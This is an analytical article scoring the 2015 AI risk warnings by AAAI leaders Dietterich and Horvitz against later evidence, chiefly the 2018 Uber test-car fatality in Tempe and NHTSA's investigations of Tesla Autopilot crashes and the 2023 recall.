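# How the 2015 warnings by AAAI leaders about AI bugs, cyberattacks, human handoff and jobs turned out

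## What the AAAI leaders said in 2015 and how it can be scored

The American computer scientists Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz argued in 2015 that the pressing dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) were faulty software, cyberattacks, botched transfers of control between people and machines, and harm to jobs and pay. Dietterich, a professor at Oregon State University, was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field. Horvitz was a former AAAI president and directed Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond, Washington. Enough time has passed to check their warnings against events on roads, in hospitals and courts, on computer networks and in the labor market.

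Dietterich and Horvitz were responding to public alarm about superintelligence, meaning a machine that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. In October 2014 the entrepreneur Elon Musk had likened AI research to summoning a demon, and in December the physicist Stephen Hawking had told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. City AM's *There is nothing to fear from the rise of artificial intelligence*, a report on Horvitz's more hopeful view, includes both remarks. By 11 January 2015 more than 70 researchers, including Dietterich and Horvitz, had signed an open letter, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a news item from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

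The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), does not mention extinction or superintelligence. Its signatories asked only for more research on making AI systems do what people want. Press coverage was more alarming, and Littman (2015), a computer scientist at Brown University, complained that same month of the "harrowing headlines" that followed the letter. Dietterich and Horvitz had thus signed the same letter as Hawking and Musk while disagreeing with them about what to fear. Asked about losing control of machine intelligence, Horvitz answered, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen" (quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft research chief hits back at AI doom & gloom*).

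### Three texts in ten months

*Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015), the first text, appeared in late January, while the AAAI was meeting in Austin, Texas. After describing everyday uses of AI such as route planning and translation, it listed three risks: errors in increasingly complex software, cyberattacks, and the "Sorcerer's Apprentice". Wladawsky-Berger (2017) later quoted the list on his technology blog. The third risk, named after the tale of an apprentice who cannot stop the broom he has enchanted, is that a machine follows a badly worded instruction literally, as when a self-driving car told to hurry to the airport endangers pedestrians. Dietterich and Horvitz wanted systems that reason about what people intend and stop to ask when in doubt. The scoring below leaves out this third risk.

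The January essay also described pilots who take over from an autopilot without a clear picture of the situation. It treated this as a problem of teamwork between people and machines and did not include it in its list of three. Jobs and pay were not on the list either.

*Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy* (Stauth, 2015), an Oregon State University press release dated 24 March, quoted Dietterich on self-driving cars and on robots that perform rescues or operate weapons: "The biggest risk is that those algorithms may not always work". Horvitz had no part in the release. Dietterich wanted engineers to build systems that stay safe even when their AI components make mistakes. Stauth also paraphrased him as saying that people with malicious intent would use AI and powerful computers to attack other computer systems. This paraphrase is the only source for the warning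 about attackers using AI, which does not appear in the other texts. In October, Dietterich and Horvitz discussed AI only as a target of attacks and as a tool of defense.

The fullest version appeared in the October issue of *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. In *Rise of Concerns about AI*, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) named five classes of risk: bugs, cybersecurity, the "Sorcerer's Apprentice", shared autonomy, and socioeconomic impacts. The autopilot problem was now a separate class, called shared autonomy, and the socioeconomic class was new.

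Other changes were in tone. In January the authors dismissed AI doomsday scenarios as science fiction. By October they had dropped that line and were asking for deeper study of superintelligence, though they still judged the danger very small and far off. They also reduced the speed of their hypothetical car from 300 miles per hour to 125. They weakened one demand as well. The January essay ended by stating flatly that nobody should put AI in control of potentially dangerous systems without a high degree of assurance that they would behave safely. In October the authors attached a comparable condition only to cyberattacks, and otherwise urged their colleagues to "work to ensure" safe behavior.

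### The four warnings and their remedies

**Software errors.** The October article opens its list with "programming errors in AI software". A programming error is a mistake people make in code or design, such as a missing rule. Engineers can in principle find it, correct it and test the correction. Much of modern AI is instead trained on data, and it can give a wrong output without any faulty line of code, because the pattern it learned from its examples does not fit the case at hand. This is a learned error, and the usual fix is different training data or an outside check on the output.

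Dietterich and Horvitz knew the difference, although their heading obscures it. Under that heading they named two unsolved technical problems. One was how to guarantee that machine-learned systems behave properly. The other was how to get good behavior in situations that the designers did not plan for or that differ from the training data. They recommended that developers test and validate AI as thoroughly as the makers of autopilots and spacecraft test their software. They also recommended that an AI system include a second process that continuously watches the first, compares its actions with the designer's core intentions, and steps in or raises an alarm when the two diverge.

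**Cyberattacks.** The AAAI leaders warned that AI is as vulnerable to attack as any other software and, more specifically, that it adds new attack surfaces, the points at which an adversary can influence a system. For example, an attacker might manipulate the training data, or alter the preferences and trade-offs encoded in a system that weighs outcomes. Either would change the system's behavior without a conventional break-in at the moment of use. They proposed using machine learning to recognize malware by its traces, and the same kind of self-monitoring as for bugs to catch abnormal internal behavior. They also said nobody should hand high-stakes decisions to an AI system without good reason to believe it would withstand a major cyberattack.

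A **handoff** is the passing of control from an automated system to a person, or back. The AAAI leaders' account of how handoffs fail is the most precise description of a mechanism in any of the 2015 texts. When control has to shift fast, a person who has not been paying very close attention lacks a detailed understanding of the situation and decides badly. Their footnote cites China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine in 1985 while the autopilot was flying. The crew failed to notice the aircraft drifting into a roll, and after the captain disconnected the autopilot, the plane fell about 30,000 feet before he recovered it. As a remedy, the leaders proposed more AI, in the form of software that predicts when a person will have to take control and supplies the critical information in time.

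Cars are the largest test of this warning, and two levels of automation matter here. The engineering association SAE International ranks driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2, also called driver assistance, the car steers and brakes while a human driver must watch the road at all times. At Level 4, the car drives itself within set limits, such as a mapped part of a city, without needing a human driver to take over. The AAAI leaders did not use these levels in 2015, but they did distinguish cars under "partial human oversight" from fully autonomous ones. Their warning applies fully to Level 2. A Level 4 car does not hand control to a driver, so it also has no driver who can step in if something goes wrong.

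**Jobs and pay.** The two men wrote that several lines of evidence suggested AI-based automation was "at least partially responsible" for the growing gap between output per person and the median wage, the wage of the worker in the middle of the distribution. They cited one book on the subject, *The Second Machine Age* by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. In a video that Communications of the ACM released with the article, Dietterich said the worry about the future was whether jobs would disappear and whether a very small part of the population would own the AI systems and collect all the gains. The two men saw the remedy as outside computer science, in economic policies and programs that would spread the benefits of higher productivity, but they did not name any.

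### Objections at the time, and what the authors said later

On an internet forum about superintelligence, one critic argued that Dietterich and Horvitz had dismissed the problem as "not new" in their January essay and then called for a machine nobody could build, one with enough common sense to know what is reasonable and enough self-knowledge to notice when it has failed to understand. The critic's larger complaint was that they never asked whether controlling a machine much cleverer than its makers would be a different kind of problem, and not only a harder one. The critic suspected that they did not believe such a machine was possible.

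Others on the forum replied that he was misreading the essay. They said he had ended his quotation just before Dietterich and Horvitz called for much more work on the risks, and that both men had signed the open letter. These replies fairly described the two men's attitude but did not supply the missing argument. Part of that argument came in October, when Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that a runaway chain of self-improvement conflicts with what computer scientists know about the limits computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. Dietterich added in the video that there is no reason to expect a threshold at which intelligence begins to feed on itself, as fission does in a nuclear chain reaction. Neither man developed the argument in detail. The dispute affects only how the four near-term warnings rank relative to superintelligence, so a reader can accept all four and still disagree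 with where Dietterich and Horvitz placed them.

Dietterich spent the following years working on the first warning. *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (Kumar, 2016) reports that the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the open letter, recommended $200,000 for his project on detecting and explaining anomalies. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017), his presidential address to the AAAI, shows how the self-monitoring discussed in 2015 might work. A detector gives every input *x* an anomaly score *A(x)*, which is high when the input looks unlike the training examples. If *A(x)* is below a threshold τ, the input goes to the trained classifier; otherwise the system declines to answer. A lower threshold catches more strange inputs but also rejects more normal ones.

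In the address, Dietterich listed five things that an AI system in a high-stakes role must withstand: mistakes by its human operators, misspecified goals, cyberattacks, errors in its model of the world, and aspects of the world that the model leaves out. He was most interested in the last, because no designer can model everything. Programming errors in the narrow sense were no longer his main concern. In his later slides, *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, he referred to errors in "authored or learned models", which is close to the distinction drawn above.

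Horvitz (2022) returned to the second warning in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity*, his testimony to a U.S. Senate subcommittee. He said there was "scarce information to date" on the active use of AI in cyberattacks, but he expected sophisticated attackers to adopt it first and others to follow quickly. He also said that protecting AI systems from attack had been "largely an afterthought". By his account, the industry had mostly not met the condition he and Dietterich set in 2015, that AI systems should be able to resist attack before they are deployed.

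More recently, Horvitz's concern has shifted to whether people can understand AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Researchers warn advanced AI agents are quietly creating a knowledge gap*, reported his view that the time left to do so is running short. The report followed an editorial in *Science* that Horvitz wrote with Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL. A Vietnamese newspaper report, *Cảnh báo AI đang tiến hóa vượt ngoài tầm hiểu biết* (Báo Gia Lai), summarized the editorial's three worries: AI systems that design and improve other AI systems, groups of AI agents that communicate in ways remote from human language, and systems that infer people's fears and insecurities from their data. The first resembles the chain reaction that he and Dietterich doubted in 2015, though the editorial emphasizes people losing track of the process rather than an explosion of intelligence.

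### Scoring warnings without dates or probabilities

Forecasters usually grade a prediction with a measure such as the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 80 percent to something that then occurred scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. No one can compute a Brier score for Dietterich and Horvitz's warnings because they gave no probabilities, deadlines, or estimates of how many people would suffer or how much money would be lost.

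That makes the warnings hard to refute. A single failure anywhere confirms that algorithms "may not always work". Much of what the leaders wrote was also advice, and good advice, if followed, can prevent the harm that would have proved it right. Some of it described things that had already happened. The autopilot accident was thirty years old, and the gap between output and wages had been growing for decades, so being right about these problems earns less credit than being right about new ones.

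The authors proposed no test of their own. The scheme used here is a later construction, and puts four questions to every case:

1. Did the harm occur?
2. Did it come about in the way the authors described?
3. How large was it against a fair baseline, meaning the rate of harm without the AI system?
4. Did the proposed remedy work, where anyone tried it?

The second and third questions matter most because vague warnings easily pass the first. A hospital program can miss sick patients and still do better than the staff did without it. A crash that happens while a car's computer is driving can have a cause unrelated to inattention. Each warning could prove wrong in a way that can be described in advance. The table splits the cyberattack warning in two because attacks on AI and attacks with AI require different evidence.

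| Warning | Fair baseline | What would count as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Software errors | The people or the conventional software that did the same job | AI in high-stakes roles causes no serious harm by malfunctioning, or no more than the baseline |
| Attacks on AI systems | Attacks on software without AI components | Attackers ignore the AI components and keep to stolen passwords and unpatched programs |
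| Attacks with AI | What human attackers achieve without it | Attackers do not use AI, or gain nothing measurable from it |
| Handoff | Human drivers on comparable roads in comparable cars | Human supervisors stay alert and take over in time, or the crashes have other causes |
| Jobs and pay | Earlier trends, and occupations that AI hardly touches | Pay keeps pace with output, or the gap has other causes; jobs with many tasks that AI can do fare like the rest |

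In the first row, an error that a system learned counts as a hit for the class of bugs, because the AAAI leaders put machine learning and unforeseen situations under that heading. It does not count as a programming error, which is the mechanism the heading names. Attacks are scored just as strictly. Corrupted training data matches an example the leaders gave, but an attack by a route they never mentioned supports only their general claim about new attack surfaces.

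The greatest risk in scoring these warnings is hindsight. Anyone who picks cases in 2026 already knows how they ended, and the cases that come to mind are those that led to an accident investigation, a lawsuit or a headline. Years in which a system worked without trouble leave few records, so a list of famous failures would confirm almost any warning. The nine cases that follow therefore include altered stop signs, a danger that researchers had predicted in detail, as well as harms that became known only after the fact. Where someone has counted the miles driven, the patients screened or the workers employed, that count gets more weight than any single incident. Because the cases are not a random sample, they can show that a kind of harm happened and how it came about, but the full counts are needed to show how often it happened.

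## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo XC90 SUV, was driving itself, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to supervise it. The crash relates to two of the 2015 warnings, those about software errors and failed handoffs to humans.

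The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, reported its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its investigators had recordings from the car's sensors and from a camera pointed at the operator. Uber intended the system to reach Level 4 on roads it had mapped in advance. Because the system was still in development, the operator had to watch the road at all times and take over in an emergency, much like the driver of a Level 2 car.

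### The last six seconds

The SUV was in the right-hand lane at about 44 miles per hour, and the woman was walking toward that lane from the median on its left. The car's software combined data from radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labeled each object as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other", then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the goal typical of its label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was assumed to have the goal of continuing along the lane.

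The table condenses the NTSB's list of recorded parameters and adds the operator's movements.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | – | – | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects the woman |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | Lidar detects her |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left | |
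| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the left lane | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the SUV's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path | Steering around her is no longer possible; software holds back braking |
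| About 1 | – | – | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path | Alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel |

The sensors detected the woman in plenty of time, but the software never recognized that she was crossing. Whenever her label changed, the software treated her as a new object and ignored her tracking history, including the steady left-to-right movement that would have shown she was crossing. It then based its prediction on the goal attached to the new label. An object labeled "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle that kept its label for more than a moment would continue up the road in the next lane. Both predictions placed her outside the SUV's path until 1.5 seconds before impact.

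The software never labeled the victim as a pedestrian. The NTSB linked this to the system's design, which made no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software assigned such people no goal, but it could still project their path from their speed if it kept labeling them as pedestrians. The design gap was therefore most dangerous when the labels kept changing.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for exceeding either of two limits: braking at 7 m/s² (0.71 g), or braking force building up at 5 m/s³. When the software finally registered an emergency, it waited one second before acting, a step Uber called action suppression, to keep the car from braking violently at false alarms. During that second, the software rechecked the hazard and the operator could take over, but no sound alerted her. The car would then brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision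 within these braking limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

The limits on braking mattered as much as the delay. With deceleration increasing at 5 m/s³, the brakes would need 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds were left. Police found that the SUV could slow at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At that rate, it would stop from 43 miles per hour in about 68 feet (*v*²/2*a*), and it had roughly 73 feet to go. Brakes take a moment to act, so a complete stop was unlikely, but immediate full braking would have brought the impact speed well below the actual 39 miles per hour.

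The SUV also had a factory-fitted Volvo system that could detect pedestrians, warn the driver and brake by itself. Uber's installation switched it off whenever the self-driving software was active. The two companies said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's walk with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. These results may be optimistic, because Volvo assumed perfect sensors and the car was traveling at about the top speed for which the pedestrian function was designed. But when Thatcham Research, a British test organization, reproduced the crash on a closed course with a dummy, the standard Volvo again either avoided the collision or slowed considerably before it. By December 2018 Uber had moved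 its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which braking command would take priority.

### The operator and the second seat

For about five of the last six seconds before the impact, the operator looked toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put her phone. She braked only after the impact. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet used to log the car's behavior, but its data showed no interaction at that time.

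While the car was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34 percent of the time looking down. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes before the crash. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

The safety driver had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The NTSB attributed her behavior to automation complacency, in which people supervising a system that usually works stop paying attention. According to the research it reviewed, people are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare. Better automation can therefore make the human backup less reliable, at least until the system no longer needs one.

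Uber had recently removed a safeguard against distracted operators. Its test cars used to carry two people, one watching the road from the driver's seat and one noting unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, about five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to one person. A new tablet had made the notes quicker to enter, and one-person crews let the company put more test cars on the road. But the operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had no colleague to notice a hazard or see that she was using a phone.

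Uber could have discovered the problem through the cameras facing its operators. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its managers caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. But they checked the recordings infrequently, and usually after someone had reported a possible violation. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

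### The dispute over the cause

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The NTSB also listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing. In a concurring statement, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable". He said Uber's managers had also shown automation complacency, since they removed the second person from the car when everything seemed to be going well.

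The human-factors specialist Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, accepts nearly all of this analysis but rejects the conclusion. He argues that if people reliably lose vigilance when they watch a dependable machine, the cause lies with whoever gave them that task. Uber had time, money and knowledge, while the operator had a few seconds. Green thinks the NTSB named the operator's failure as the probable cause because it came last before the impact. He also points out that the list of contributing factors omits the faults in the software. The NTSB did criticize the software at length elsewhere in its findings.

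Green also objects that "automation complacency" is a label rather than an explanation, because investigators infer the complacency from the crash and then use it to explain the crash. This is a fair caution about the term, but it does not refute the research. The claim that people miss more failures when failures are rarer can be tested, and the NTSB cited experiments on the subject and studies of real accidents.

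Green's boldest claim is that the operator's inattention made no difference, because very few operators watching the road would have avoided the woman. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice and respond to her. In a police test at the site, an officer driving at 5 miles per hour saw a stand-in from 637 feet away, but the officer was looking for someone. A driver who did not expect a person there, at night and just after a curve, would have done worse. Two seconds leaves little margin, so Green has reason to doubt that every attentive driver would have stopped. The operator's inattention may still have mattered, because even late braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

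How the 2015 warnings apply to Tempe depends mainly on whether Green or the NTSB is right. In Green's account, the crash was mainly a case of bad software, and the failed handoff explains little. The NTSB's account implies that the crash required both failures. The NTSB's view fits the evidence better, though its choice of a single probable cause obscures how much of the operator's failure Uber could have foreseen.

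### Three failures that had to coincide

Ignoring the tracking history and leaving out a goal for people who cross outside crosswalks were programming errors. Engineers could find and rewrite the faulty rules, and they did so after the crash. The unstable labels look more like a learned error, although the NTSB did not describe how Uber had trained the software that assigned them. Action suppression worked as its designers intended, and Green calls it "a feature, not a bug". It was still a poor design decision, because Uber relied on the operator to act during that second but did not alert her.

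Uber had foreseen the situation, but its software had no rule for a person crossing there. The company trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, and several told investigators that they encountered them routinely.

The handoff failed almost completely. Dietterich and Horvitz had described a person who must suddenly take control without understanding what is happening. In Tempe, the car alerted the operator 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for even an attentive person to respond. Until then, Uber relied on the operator to notice the danger unprompted. The Irish Times' *Web Log*, in its summary of the October 2015 article, illustrated the risk with a self-driving car that drives through roadworks it has not detected. The Uber car did detect the woman, but for more than four seconds it did not alert the operator that its software could not consistently classify her.

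None of these failures had to be fatal on its own. Operators had coped with jaywalkers before. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have avoided the woman or hit her at a lower speed, even with the faulty software. Better software might also have saved her despite the distracted operator. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how Uber replayed the sensor data through a September 2018 version of its software, which recognized a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash it already understood, so the result shows that the faults could be corrected but not how the new version would handle other unexpected situations.

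### The missing warning about the company

The NTSB put much of its emphasis on the organization that builds and runs an AI system, and the four warnings contain little about this. It used the term safety culture for the values, attitudes and skills that shape how an organization manages risk. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. That job fell to the head of operations, who had other duties and no experience in safety management. The company applied its drug-testing policy only sporadically and did not test the operator after the crash.

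No one at Uber had the specific job of assessing the combined effect of its decisions on safety. Uber switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking for an engineering reason, limited its own system's emergency braking to reduce false alarms, and removed the second operator to put more cars on the road. Each decision also removed a layer of protection. State regulators did not assess the combined effect either, and Arizona required no safety application from a company testing with a person in the car.

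The AAAI leaders called for thorough testing and assumed that companies would be willing to do it. They did not discuss what happens when a company is unwilling, or when it tests an unfinished system among people who never agreed to take part.

### Verdict on Tempe

The harm came about largely as the AAAI leaders described. An inattentive operator failed to take over from software that could not handle a situation outside its design. The case closely but not exactly matches their account of handoffs, because the operator's main problem was receiving no usable request to decide, rather than deciding badly under pressure.

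One death cannot establish how dangerous Uber's cars were compared with human drivers, and the NTSB did not give the total mileage needed to calculate a rate. Its figures for the site allow only a crude comparison. Northbound traffic was 16,800 vehicles a day, or about 61 million passes in ten years, and local records listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries there in that period. Uber's cars killed someone after about 50,000 runs of the route. This is only weak evidence that Uber's cars were more dangerous, since the site was chosen because someone died there.

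Before the crash, Uber had largely not tried the remedies that the AAAI leaders proposed in 2015. They wanted a second, independent process to monitor the first. Volvo's braking system resembled one, but Uber had switched it off. They also proposed giving human operators critical information in time, which the car did not do. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept Volvo's system on, put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the operator looked away. The simulations suggest that such measures could have saved the woman's life. By the time of the NTSB's report, however, Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour, which was too limited to show whether the measures worked.

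## Tesla Autopilot and Full Self-Driving: drivers who must supervise

Tesla relies on the private owners of millions of cars to watch the road, the job Uber paid its operator in Tempe to do. These cars' crash records are the largest body of evidence on the handoff warning. Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead. Full Self-Driving (FSD), which costs extra, also makes turns, changes lanes and responds to traffic lights. Tesla classifies both systems as driver assistance (Level 2), so despite FSD's name, the driver must supervise them.

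### Why supervising a machine is hard

Psychologists had explained the difficulty long before 2015. Bainbridge (1983) wrote in *Ironies of Automation* about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits where computers did most of the work. She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, which usually means watching the machine and stepping in when it fails.

Experiments going back to 1950 had shown that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention to a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge concluded that an alarm is needed to detect problems, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a written log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

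Stepping in is also hard for someone who has not been in control. Plant operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must act at once has no time for this and has to decide with minimal information, which is the problem Dietterich and Horvitz described in 2015. Skills also fade with disuse, although emergencies tend to demand more skill than usual.

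Automation can hide a fault by compensating for it until no one can control it. Two years after Bainbridge's paper, this happened in the China Airlines accident that Dietterich and Horvitz cited, when the autopilot's corrections masked the effect of the lost engine power.

That crew had 30,000 feet of altitude to recover. A car at 65 miles per hour covers about 95 feet every second, so its driver may have only a few seconds. Bainbridge thought only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that fast. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the system. She also thought people could learn fast, accurate reactions only on a realistic simulator, but Tesla's customers need only an ordinary driving license.

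Her half-hour limit may not apply exactly to cars, since a road offers more to look at than a control panel. But drivers do admit to getting distracted. CBT News' *Many drivers using partially automated vehicles treat them as fully self-driving* covers a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund. Regular users of driver assistance from General Motors, Nissan and Tesla said they were more likely to eat or text with the system on than when driving unassisted.

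### What investigators found in 956 crashes

In 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under a tractor-trailer crossing its path in Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated and closed the case without seeking a recall, according to AgriNews (2023). More Teslas then hit emergency vehicles parked on highways. NHTSA opened a new investigation in August 2021, starting with 11 crashes at scenes marked by warning lights, flares or cones, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

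By June 2022 NHTSA was analyzing 16 crashes into emergency and road maintenance vehicles. In the crashes with video, the scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact, or about 760 feet at 65 miles per hour. In the eleven collisions with detailed data on the driver, none of the drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before impact, on average.

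NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes, reported up to August 2023, in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It studied video, data logs and crash recorders in depth for 446 of them and relied mainly on Tesla's own descriptions for the other 510. It then set aside 489 crashes, mostly because another vehicle was at fault, the data were insufficient, or Autopilot was off or irrelevant. The 489 also included 75 crashes involving an early version of FSD, according to the counts in NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

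NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation that April, divides the remaining 467 crashes into three types.

| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 211 | 13 | The car struck something in its path that an attentive driver had time to avoid or at least to hit less hard |
| Loss of grip | 145 | 0 | The car left a wet or slippery road while Autopilot was steering |
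| Cancelled steering | 111 | 0 | The driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering, and the car left the road |

The frontal crashes killed 14 people. In 109 of the crashes, investigators could measure how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. It was visible for ten seconds or more in 19 cases, five to ten seconds in 40, two to five seconds in 42, and less than two seconds in eight. NHTSA also determined how drivers responded in 135 incidents. Drivers braked less than one second before impact or not at all in 82 percent of these, and steered that late or not at all in 78 percent.

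These percentages rule out the explanation that most of these hazards appeared too suddenly for anyone to react. They do not measure how often handoffs fail, because crash files leave out drivers who looked up and braked in time. The agency also gave no comparable figures for people driving without Autopilot, who hit visible objects too.

NHTSA found that drivers using Autopilot had crashed while meeting Tesla's requirements for staying engaged. At the time, the car judged attention by checking for hands on the steering wheel, which some drivers found easy to fool. After comparing Autopilot with other manufacturers' driver assistance, the agency called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with few limits on the system's use. The name also drew criticism because "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control, while other companies used words such as "assist"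 or "team".

Dietterich and Horvitz had worried about control passing to a person too abruptly, but in the crashes with cancelled steering, drivers did not notice that they had taken control. Autopilot combines automatic steering with cruise control, which manages speed. If the driver turned the wheel hard enough, the automatic steering switched off but the cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed with no one steering. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override.

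Other manufacturers' systems that the agency tested paused when the driver adjusted the steering, then resumed by themselves. An IIHS survey of 1,260 owners suggests that this design also helps drivers pay attention. Drivers were more likely to stay involved if moving the wheel did not switch the system off, according to Teslarati, a news site about Tesla. The survey compared owners of different cars, so some of the difference may come from the owners rather than the design.

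### Whether driver assistance prevents crashes

Tesla defends its systems with statistics showing that its cars travel more miles between crashes with Autopilot than without it. The company typically counts a crash only when an airbag or another explosive safety device, such as a seat-belt tensioner, fires. NHTSA found that airbags deployed in only 18 percent of police-reported US crashes in 2021.

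This makes comparisons with the national average misleading. If Teslas crashed as often as other cars but Tesla counted only 18 of every 100 crashes, its cars would appear to travel about 5.6 times as far between crashes (1/0.18) as other cars do in the police figures. Comparing Teslas on Autopilot with Teslas under manual control avoids this error but introduces another, because people use driver assistance mostly on highways, where cars crash less often per mile even without it.

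Comparisons of raw crash counts between manufacturers have the opposite bias. They would make Tesla look worse than its competitors because its cars report many crashes automatically over the cellular network, while most other companies learn of a crash only when a customer files a claim. Tesla still misses crashes when a car has no signal or the impact breaks its antenna, and NHTSA found some that the company had not known about. For these reasons, the agency did not rely on a simple comparison of crash rates and looked at how each crash had happened.

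The reporting problems continued. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of crash reports that Tesla had submitted late (NHTSA, 2025). Tesla blamed a data collection fault that it said it had fixed.

The IIHS and its sister organization, the Highway Loss Data Institute, compared insurance claims for BMW and Nissan cars with different levels of equipment, using data from insurers that cover 85 percent of private passenger vehicles in the United States. Cars with automated steering in addition to simpler safety features did not have statistically significantly fewer claims than cars with only the simpler features. The records did not show whether the system was on or what kind of road the car was on, so many low-speed collisions in town could have hidden a benefit on highways.

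Jessica Cicchino, a researcher at the institute, therefore compared the same cars using police reports, which do identify the road. BMWs with driver assistance crashed about as often as BMWs that only helped drivers stay in their lane. Nissans with driver assistance crashed less often on highways, but also on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or below, where drivers would seldom have used it. Something else about those cars or their owners probably explains the difference.

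IIHS president David Harkey told Reuters in March 2024 that insurance claims showed no reduction from these more advanced systems. Automatic emergency braking cuts rear-end collisions by half, according to the same report in Claims Journal. It needs no supervision because it monitors the driver's response and brakes when the driver fails to, whereas driver assistance requires the driver to monitor the system and step in when it fails.

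Cicchino did not study Teslas. The insurance research found no benefit from driver assistance, but did not show that it causes more crashes than it prevents. Finding no benefit still weakens the argument that drivers' lapses are acceptable because the system is already known to save lives.

### The 2023 recall

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States with Autopilot. A software update made visual alerts more prominent, made automatic steering simpler to turn on and off, and suspended it for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla disputed the analysis by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) but carried out the recall voluntarily, as Digital Trends noted. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that the update had reached nearly 99 percent of the cars by January 2026.

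On the day NHTSA closed its first investigation, it opened another into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update, all of the types in the table above. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it. The agency also tested updated cars with the cabin camera covered and found no difference in when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). It then asked Tesla how it had used research on human behavior to design and test the update, the Associated Press (2024) reported.

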